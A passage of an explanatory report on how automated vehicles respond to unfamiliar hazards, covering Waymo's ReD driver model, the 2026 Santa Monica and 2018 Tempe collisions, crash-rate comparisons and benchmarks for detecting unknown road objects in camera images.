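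In the first scenario, a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In one run, both vehicles were travelling at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds. ReD took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to change pedals, for a total of 1.4 seconds. Across 280 runs with different speeds and gaps, its response times followed the pattern in the meta-analysis of human drivers. Like people, it braked harder when a collision was closer. Its choice between braking and swerving agreed with the general findings of earlier studies, but those studies had too little detail for a strict test.

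The second scenario copies an experiment at the University of Leeds, in which an oncoming car steered towards the participant's lane in a driving simulator. When the car crossed at a steep angle, most participants escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder. At an angle in between, it headed straight at them and most crashed. With the same settings as in the first scenario, ReD reproduced all three outcomes and crashed in 65% of runs at the middle angle, slightly less often than people did. It also matched people's long typical response times of around 3.5 to 4 seconds from the start of the incursion. It did not reproduce how people's steering responses varied between the three angles.

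Schumann and colleagues then changed parts of the model to find out which ones mattered. Some of the features that make ReD resemble a person also contribute to its crashes. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, ReD responded much faster than people. Without uncertainty in its forecasts of the other car's path, it avoided every collision in the second scenario but, unlike people, almost always steered left. Letting it compare ten times as many plans reduced crashes at the middle angle from 65% to 50%.

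This complicates the use of ReD as a standard. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, yet an automated car could match it and still crash in most runs at the middle angle. Some of those crashes may be hard to criticise, though. An early swerve avoided a crash only because the oncoming car kept going. If that car had turned back into its own lane, the same swerve could have caused a collision.

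### From swerving cars to falling loads

Both scenarios involve a familiar object that behaves oddly, which is only one way a hazard can be unfamiliar. For this kind of hazard, ReD has the advantage of needing no earlier example of a driver making that particular mistake, because its forecasts include any path a car could physically take. ReD initially gives little weight to paths that break traffic rules. But if nearly every remaining path breaks them, it has to act on those paths, because the weights always add up to one.

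A mattress is harder to model because ReD forecasts movement with simplified equations for how a car steers, which do not describe something that slides and folds. Traffic rules do not help predict its path either. ReD also estimates an object's distance from the size of its image, which requires an estimate of the object's real width. It measures the severity of a collision by the relative speed at impact, so hitting an empty cardboard box would count as just as severe as hitting a concrete block at the same speed. The research on intuitive physics suggests that people can often use general knowledge to tell the two apart.

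Researchers could give ReD better equations for loose objects and a way to represent which objects are soft. They would then need to compare it with people facing such objects. Waymo's statement that ReD can be applied to various scenarios reasonably describes its design, but the published evidence covers only two scenarios, which can't replace that comparison.

Surprise could give a machine some basis for responding to a hazard even without examples of it. A system that predicts where things will be can detect when a prediction fails, even if it cannot classify what it is tracking. Anomaly scores apply a similar idea to camera images. However, a failed prediction alone is not enough to determine whether the system should brake.

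### The collision in Santa Monica

Waymo used a model of a human driver to defend one of its cars after it struck a child in January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January, the car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and was empty. It turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her with its front right side. She reported minor injuries.

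Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

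Waymo did not name the model or publish the calculation with the statement. If the model was NIEON, the calculation needed an assumption about how hard a person would brake, because NIEON predicts only when the person would respond. ReD simulates braking too, but Schumann and colleagues tested it only in situations involving other vehicles.

The estimate depends on a very small timing difference. If the car and the imaginary human both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the human would hit the child at 14 mph if they started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. NIEON's predictions for the four simulator experiments were off by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. The error was smallest in the experiment where the danger developed fastest, which is the closest match to a child running out. The estimate may therefore well be about right, but a range would be more informative than a single speed.

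The comparison also appears to take the approach speed as given. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. With equally hard braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). If the car had been going 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped just short of where it hit the child. The outcome would also have depended on where she was by then, but a small reduction in speed could have mattered as much as a fast response.

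The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is mainly concerned with how cautious the car was before the child appeared. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. The agency noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It also planned to examine whether the car obeyed speed limits and what Waymo did after the impact. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its account on 3 March.

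A child running out between stationary vehicles is a surprising but familiar hazard, and the standard reason for driving slowly past parked cars. In the framework of Engström and colleagues, a careful driver does better here even before slowing down, because someone who already thinks a child may appear starts with a higher probability and needs less evidence to brake. The collision is therefore some evidence of how fast Waymo's car responds, but little evidence of how it would handle something absent from its training data.

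Waymo also created the benchmark it used to judge its car. Its employees wrote the NIEON paper and co-wrote the one on ReD. Peer review offers some protection against bias, and Waymo has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test the model. To check the 14 mph figure, they would also need the positions and speeds used to calculate it.

### Crash rates and what they average over

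One collision cannot show whether a fleet of cars is safer than human drivers. To assess that, Waymo publishes the crash rates of its driverless cars and compares them with those of human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
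| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures count crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense city districts tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because it assumes that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

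Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The rate of serious crashes supports this, but for all injury crashes the human rate is only five to six times Waymo's. The serious-crash comparison is also the least certain, because Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected at human rates.

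In January 2026, before the latest figures, Zipper's (2026) *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* questioned whether anyone could yet make such claims. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposite view. The journalist Timothy Lee told the magazine that it would be better if outsiders did some of the analysis that only Waymo's researchers had done, but that the data were available to them.

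The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has since made its own comparison in Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin. Axios reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own result. For crashes of all kinds, the reduction was 68%, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The study still relied on Waymo's mileage figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that companies are not required to report mileage and that Waymo's competitors do not report it, so outsiders cannot calculate those competitors' crash rates.

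The agreement between the two analyses makes the overall result hard to dismiss. A better objection, made in the Streetsblog article, is that the average human driver is too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo uses NIEON to assess how its cars handle individual conflicts, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

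Even a perfectly measured average crash rate would not show how well the cars handle unfamiliar hazards. Suppose that such hazards cause 1% of human injury crashes, or about 0.04 per million miles, and that Waymo's cars have five times as many of these crashes per mile, or about 0.19 per million miles. Waymo's total could still be 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than for human drivers. The total could also be the same if the cars were much better than people at handling unfamiliar hazards.

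Waymo's results vary widely by type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected at human rates, and in 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. These categories describe which vehicles or people collided and how, but not whether the situation was unusual. A swerve round a mattress into another car would count as an ordinary two-vehicle crash, and a safe stop would not appear in the data.

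The results are also limited to urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison does not cover hazards such as a mattress on a freeway. To measure how well people and automated cars handle such hazards, researchers would need to know how often each meets them, including encounters where nothing goes wrong, which police reports do not record.

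## The Tempe crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was still in development, and Uber relied on an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB investigated the crash with access to the car's own data, which, unlike crash rates, can show why a car failed to stop.

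### The last six seconds

Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, and the speed limit was 45 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
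|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
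| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert for a right turn at the next junction, not in reaction to Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

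### How the software lost her path

The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and from a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

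The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross there, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB's conclusion that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians is therefore slightly too simple.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. This left it with a single position, which was not enough to calculate speed or direction. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), a paper on tracing such failures to their cause, attributes the wrong prediction, and ultimately the collision, to the loss of the earlier positions.

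The timeline suggests that the loss of history was only part of the problem. The label stayed at "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, yet the software still predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. It then labelled her a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across it. In both periods the system had some history to use, but it apparently gave more weight to its assumptions about the label.

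### Which part failed

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor faults. The software never classified her correctly, and its label for her kept changing. At times it labeled her as unknown, so the failure was not simply that of a closed-set classifier, which must choose from a fixed list. The unknown label did not help because the prediction software treated unknown objects as stationary.

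Prediction was therefore the more serious failure. It also affected planning. The system treated Herzberg as a static object, so 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer to the right of her, the direction in which she was walking.

The system's planning was also flawed. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the system could not prevent the collision within its braking limits after the delay, it did not brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact.

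The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. Police tests found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet, so in principle it could just have stopped in time. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up. Even if the system had started braking at once, the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

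Tracking was also unstable in a 2023 crash in San Francisco, where another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the robotaxi had tracked her for more than half a minute but dropped that track two seconds before hitting her. After that, it classified and tracked her only intermittently.

The Tempe crash is weak evidence that machines fail because they lack examples. It is unclear whether the classifier's training data included people pushing bicycles. But Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and its training course simulated them with motorised dummies. Uber designed the system to treat unknown objects as static, and more pictures of pedestrians would not have changed that design.

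### Predicting a path without a label

The system could have predicted the danger without identifying what Herzberg was. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb when radar first detected her. The NTSB puts her just inside the left through lane 1.7 seconds later. Based on the road's dimensions, the edge of that lane was about 20 feet from the kerb, so she was crossing the road at nearly 6 feet per second, a brisk walk.

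At that moment, the car was 3.9 seconds from the point of impact. If the pedestrian continued at the same speed, she would be about 42 feet from the kerb when the car arrived. The car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet from the kerb. A simple straight-line forecast at that point would therefore have placed her in the car's path, even without identifying what she was.

Both positions are approximate, but an error of one foot in either would shift the forecast by only two or three feet, which still leaves her in the lane. Measurement errors matter much more over shorter intervals. If a position is wrong by half a foot and the software compares it with one from a tenth of a second earlier, a stationary object can appear to move at 5 feet per second. This is a good reason for the software to use assumptions about how vehicles and bicycles normally move, but it should rely on them less as evidence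 of sideways movement builds up.

The forecast would have come early enough for the car to stop. The car was 243 feet away and needed about 138 feet to stop under Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could increase. It could have started braking as late as about 2.3 seconds before impact. Methods that detect obstacles without classifying them can help when a car would otherwise fail to detect an object, but this car already had the positions it needed.

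Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash. When Uber ran the sensor data through software from September 2018, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and the new software classified Herzberg correctly, so the test doesn't show whether keeping the history alone would have been enough.

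The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo were concerned that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, but slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at the upper end of the speed range for its pedestrian system. Volvo's finding has some independent support from a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting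 it.

### What the operator was doing

Uber's operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She had put her phone there, and records show her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

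The safety driver spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down, nearly 11 minutes in total. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less well than they should. Research has found that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. The problem resembles the missed hazards in the glance experiments, except that those participants were watching the screen.

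Complacency may explain why the safety driver felt safe looking away, but the distraction was still voluntary. The streaming on her phone began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car entered a public road, and Uber banned phone use while driving.

### Would an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It did not assume that a person would have noticed Herzberg as early as the radar detected her, because the car was then still on a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time.

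That figure looks low. It is close to the 1.8 seconds left after subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds available, but this subtraction leaves out the extra time a braking car takes to cover the same distance. The car needed about 70 feet to stop, so it could have travelled 173 feet before braking, which would have taken about 2.6 seconds. With gentler braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the driver would have had about 2.3 seconds.

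Green's standard response time of 1.5 seconds for a surprise is within all of these limits. But average response times in some simulator experiments exceeded three seconds. A driver who took three seconds to respond and then braked fully would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph.

The crash happened in the dark, and Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better than the recording suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the car saw a colleague in similar clothing from 637 feet away. The test shows that Herzberg was visible, but because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, it doesn't show how soon an unsuspecting driver would have noticed her.

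An attentive supervisor also has a harder decision than an attentive driver. A driver can brake on seeing a person approach the lane, but Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator might therefore reasonably wait to see whether the system would brake first. The NTSB's calculation does not separately allow for this wait, which could use up much of the spare time.

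### The company's part

Uber had dropped several safeguards against inattentive operators. Until autumn 2017, its test cars carried a second employee who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the operator as well, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. In their occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so Uber had clear evidence of the problem before the crash.

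The company also had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. After the crash, it brought back the second employee and installed cameras that warn an operator who looks away for several seconds.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips, and that the term "automation complacency" implies the fault was in the operator's mind. The NTSB's statement that people are very poor at monitoring automation supports part of his argument, but routine alone doesn't explain why the operator was streaming a television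 show during the drive.

An NTSB finding of probable cause does not decide legal liability. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). According to an account quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator, but this is hard to reconcile with Uber's settlement.

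## Finding road objects that were not in the training data

In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, but the software then mispredicted her path. A car can also fail one step earlier, by treating the road as empty when it contains an object that was not in the training data. Such objects can include road debris. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research body, that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

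Most research on this problem uses semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of a camera image. A second method then gives each pixel an anomaly score, and pixels above a threshold count as part of an unknown object. If this works, a mattress on the road appears as a patch of high scores surrounded by low ones.

### The test images

Researchers compare methods on shared sets of labelled images, called benchmarks. They usually count an object as unfamiliar if it is outside the classes that networks learn from Cityscapes, a collection of street images mostly from German cities. There are typically 19 of these classes, such as road, car, person and sky.

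The Lost and Found dataset, released in 2016, shows obstacles that its makers placed on German streets. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) reports that it has 2,104 images and 37 types of obstacle. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) counts only nine types, presumably because it groups the objects more coarsely. The labels mark obstacles and free road but nothing beside the road. Chan and colleagues found mistakes in the labels and objected that Lost and Found treats children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. Their cleaned version, Lost and Found NoKnown, has 1,043 test images with 1,709 labelled obstacles. The average obstacle covers about 0.08% of the image, the area of a square roughly 40 pixels wide.

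Fishyscapes combines real and artificial images. One part reuses 375 images from Lost and Found and adds labels for the roadside. Another, Fishyscapes Static, has 1,030 Cityscapes scenes with animals and household items from other photographs pasted in at random sizes and positions. Pasting is an easy way to add variety, but the results can be odd, such as an aeroplane hanging above a street. A third part used objects collected automatically from the internet, with more to be added over time, but Zhao and colleagues report no updates since August 2022.

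Chan and colleagues created SegmentMeIfYouCan because they thought the existing benchmarks had too little variety. They also kept the test labels private, so that nobody could tune a method to them. The benchmark has two tracks:

- The anomaly track has 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of object such as animals and unusual vehicles. Anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes counts as an anomaly, wherever it is in the image.
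- The obstacle track has 327 images with 388 obstacles of 31 types, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Any object surrounded by drivable road counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known. A discoloured patch of road does not.

The obstacle track is closer to what a car needs, since a car must also avoid familiar objects in its lane. Thirty-one object types is still a small sample of what can fall off a lorry. All these benchmarks use single images, so they can test new objects and objects in odd places, but not odd movement or temporary changes to road rules.

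### How researchers score a method

For a given threshold, precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that the method flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it summarises performance across all thresholds in one number.

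A perfect method has an AP of 100%. Random scoring has an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is about 14% on the anomaly track and 0.3% on the obstacle track. The same AP is therefore a larger improvement over random scoring on the obstacle track.

The other common measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. Researchers lower the threshold until the method catches 95% of the unknown-object pixels, and then calculate

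FPR95 = ordinary pixels flagged / all ordinary pixels.

Both measures count pixels, which favours large and nearby objects. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree view produces images 1,920 pixels wide. A mattress two metres wide and 25 centimetres high fills nearly 14,000 pixels at ten metres but only about 280 at seventy metres. If one image showed a mattress at each distance, a method could detect 98% of the mattress pixels while completely missing the far mattress, which is the one the car still has time to avoid.

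Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, recommend also checking whether a method finds whole objects, but they note that the benchmarks discard any predicted region smaller than 50 pixels in this check. With the same camera, a box 30 centimetres wide and high would cover about 50 pixels at 70 metres.

### Scores from the network's own output

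The simplest anomaly score uses the probabilities that the network already produces. It is called maximum softmax probability, after the final step that turns raw scores into probabilities:

anomaly score = 1 − (highest class probability).

This method relies on a network being less confident about objects that were not in its training data. But the network may also have low confidence about a familiar van, because car, truck and bus all fit fairly well and share the probability. It can also be too confident about an unfamiliar object, because an object that fits every class badly can still get a high probability for one of them, as in the earlier mattress example. On the obstacle track, the method has an AP of only 15.7%.

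The energy score keeps the information that the probabilities lose. If z is the raw score for a class, then

energy = −T × log [sum of exp(z/T) over all classes],

where T is a constant, often set to 1. Higher energy means that the pixel looks less familiar. Suppose a network with three classes gives one pixel raw scores of 2, 1 and 4, and another pixel −1, −2 and 1. In both cases the top probability is 0.84, so the simpler method cannot separate them. Their energies are −4.17 and −1.17, which correctly marks the second pixel as a poorer fit to the known classes.

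The maximum logit method, which uses only the largest raw score, would also separate these two pixels (4 against 1). With T = 1, the negated energy exceeds the largest raw score by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, so the two methods often rank pixels similarly. Shoeb and colleagues compared maximum logit with a score based on how evenly the probabilities are spread, using the same underlying network for both. On Lost and Found NoKnown, maximum logit reached an AP of 60.2% and the other score reached 36.9%.

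None of these scores is guaranteed to work, because the network learned to tell the 19 classes apart, and it can do that and still give a mattress high raw scores.

### Training on pasted-in objects

Engineers can instead train the network to be unsure. In outlier exposure, they cut objects from a general photo collection, paste them into street scenes and add a second goal to the training:

total loss = loss on ordinary pixels + λ × loss on pasted pixels.

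Training reduces the loss, and λ sets how much the pasted objects count toward it. In one version, called Maximized Entropy, the second term falls as the network spreads its probability more evenly across the classes. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, −sum of p × log p. With 19 classes, it peaks at about 2.94, when each class has a probability of 1/19.

When Shoeb and colleagues added this training to their own network, AP on the obstacle track rose from 42.7% to 81.5%, but accuracy in segmenting the known classes fell by about two percentage points. That drop matters because known classes such as cars and pedestrians appear on the road far more often than unfamiliar objects such as mattresses.

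Shoeb and colleagues also ask whether an object still counts as out-of-distribution once a network has trained on outliers. This is relevant to the claim that a machine without examples has no basis for a response. A network that flags a mattress after training on pasted giraffes has had no examples of mattresses, but it has had thousands of examples of things that don't belong on a road. This is a little like a driver drawing on knowledge from outside driving, though the network has a far narrower range of examples to draw on.

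Likelihood ratios use the pasted objects differently. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leave the segmentation network unchanged, so it stays just as accurate on known classes. They take its internal description x of each pixel, a list of numbers called features, and ask how much more likely x would be for an unknown object than for a known one:

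likelihood ratio = P(x | unknown) / P(x | known).

Estimating either probability directly is difficult because x contains 1,024 numbers. A small extra network avoids this by learning to distinguish pasted pixels from ordinary ones. If the network estimates a probability q that a pixel is pasted, and training treats the two kinds as equally common, Bayes' rule gives q/(1 − q) as the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, q = 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

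The weakness is that pasted objects are only stand-ins for real ones. Given something unlike either group, an ordinary classifier may still choose one with great confidence. Hölle and colleagues therefore train the small network to output separate amounts of evidence for "unknown" and "known", and calculate the ratio as

(evidence for unknown + 1) / (evidence for known + 1).

With no evidence either way, the ratio is 1, which is still well above the ratio for clear road, where the evidence for "known" is strong. The change helped most on Lost and Found NoKnown, where FPR95 fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. The boxes and pallets in that dataset differ considerably from the pasted objects.

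### Objects that every class rejects

Some of the strongest methods work with regions instead of separate pixels. A network called Mask2Former proposes a set of masks, each covering a region that seems to belong together, and estimates a class for each mask. For a given pixel, the support for class k is

q(k) = sum over masks of [probability that the mask shows class k] × [how fully the mask covers the pixel].

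A method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", then calculates

anomaly score = −sum over classes of tanh(q(k)),

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1, so that no class can dominate the total. Suppose one mask fully covers a road pixel and the network is 95% sure that it shows road. The score is about −0.74. If two classes each have support of only 0.1 for a mattress pixel, the score is about −0.2, which is higher and so more anomalous. Unlike the probabilities of a closed-set classifier, the support does not have to add up to one, so every class can reject the mattress.

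RbA trained without pasted objects still has an AP of 87.9% and an FPR95 of 3.3% on the obstacle track, according to Shoeb and colleagues. Adding pasted objects to the training raises AP to 95.1% and cuts FPR95 to 0.08%. The pasted objects therefore greatly reduce false alarms, but the network could already detect most of the obstacles without them.

Methods that work with regions can miss small objects, because the network may never propose a mask for them. This may be why RbA has an FPR95 of 22.6% on Lost and Found NoKnown, even with pasted objects. Another method, which compares likelihoods for regions proposed by a general segmentation model, has an FPR95 of 100% on the same dataset. If more than 5% of the obstacle pixels never receive a useful score, the threshold has to drop until the method flags the whole road.

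### The best results so far

The table compares several methods using figures from Shoeb and colleagues, Hölle and colleagues, and Mu, Chen and Xu's *LARAD* (2026). A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Method | Obstacle track, AP | Obstacle track, FPR95 | Lost and Found NoKnown, AP | Lost and Found NoKnown, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 15.7% | 16.6% | 30.1% | 33.2% |
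| Maximized Entropy | 85.1% | 0.75% | 77.9% | 9.7% |
| PixOOD | 88.9% | 0.30% | 85.1% | 4.5% |
| RbA with pasted objects | 95.1% | 0.08% | 79.3% | 22.6% |
| Likelihood ratio (Hölle and colleagues) | 91.1% | 0.19% | 80.9% | 1.2% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 95.3% | 0.07% | – | – |
| LARAD | 90.6% | 0.07% | – | – |

Methods have improved greatly on the obstacle track. When set to detect 95% of obstacle pixels, maximum softmax probability flags about 2,400 obstacle pixels in an average image, but also about 135,000 ordinary ones. At the same detection rate, LARAD and MultiShiftSeg each flag fewer than 600 ordinary pixels. LARAD also has an average precision of 96.6% on the anomaly track, the highest that Mu and colleagues list.

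No method is best on every benchmark, though, so a developer who picks one by its rank on a single benchmark could find that it does much worse on another. PixOOD, which trains without outliers, has the best AP in the table on Lost and Found NoKnown. On the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, its AP is 93.6%, compared with 77.8% for LARAD. But on the anomaly track, PixOOD's FPR95 is 54.3%, compared with 2.5% for LARAD.

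Averages across benchmarks can also be misleading. Hölle and colleagues claim the lowest average FPR95 across five benchmarks, at 2.5%, and list 3.5% for a rival method, UNO. But the four UNO rates in their table average 2.4%, while their own method averages 2.8% on the same four benchmarks. UNO also trained on more data, so these averages don't show which method is better.

Cars often use object detectors, which draw boxes round objects instead of scoring every pixel. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) points out that many earlier methods only judge whether a box the detector has already drawn contains something unknown, so they cannot recover an object the detector missed.

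Ilyas and colleagues added an "unknown" class to a detector and trained it on artificial objects. On images from the obstacle track, it found 474 of 557 obstacles. A detector trained only on known classes found 142, even though boxes with any label counted. The new detector drew 471 false boxes, so about half of its detections were wrong. On the Lost and Found dataset, it found 65% of the obstacles.

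### From pixels to false alarms on the road

One per cent of a 1,920 by 1,080 image is about 20,700 pixels, more than seventy times as many as the mattress covers at seventy metres. Software can filter out these pixels if they are scattered in specks, but a single patch of that size would look like a large object.

The number of false alarms per hour is more meaningful to a driver or passenger. At 10 frames a second, a car checks 36,000 frames an hour. If 0.1% of them produce a false alarm, the car raises 36 false alarms an hour. If it meets one dangerous unknown object every hundred hours and never misses one, it will still raise 3,600 false alarms for each real hazard.

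The car could wait for an alarm in two successive frames. This would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours if errors in different frames were independent, but that is unlikely, because a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. At 100 km/h, the car also travels nearly three metres during each extra frame.

Raising the threshold is the other obvious way to reduce false alarms, but it makes a system miss more real hazards, as people did in the glance experiments when hazards were rare. Uber's one-second braking delay was also a response to false alarms. Average precision (AP) doesn't show the effect of choosing a particular threshold because it summarizes performance across all of them. Shoeb and colleagues note that a developer has to choose a threshold in advance, usually with few labelled unknown objects as a guide, and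 that a small change can greatly alter some methods' results.

Speed also matters. Several of the best methods use networks with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for a car's computer. A method that needs half a second per image would use up all the time the earlier stopping example allowed before braking.

### Blur, dirt and bad weather

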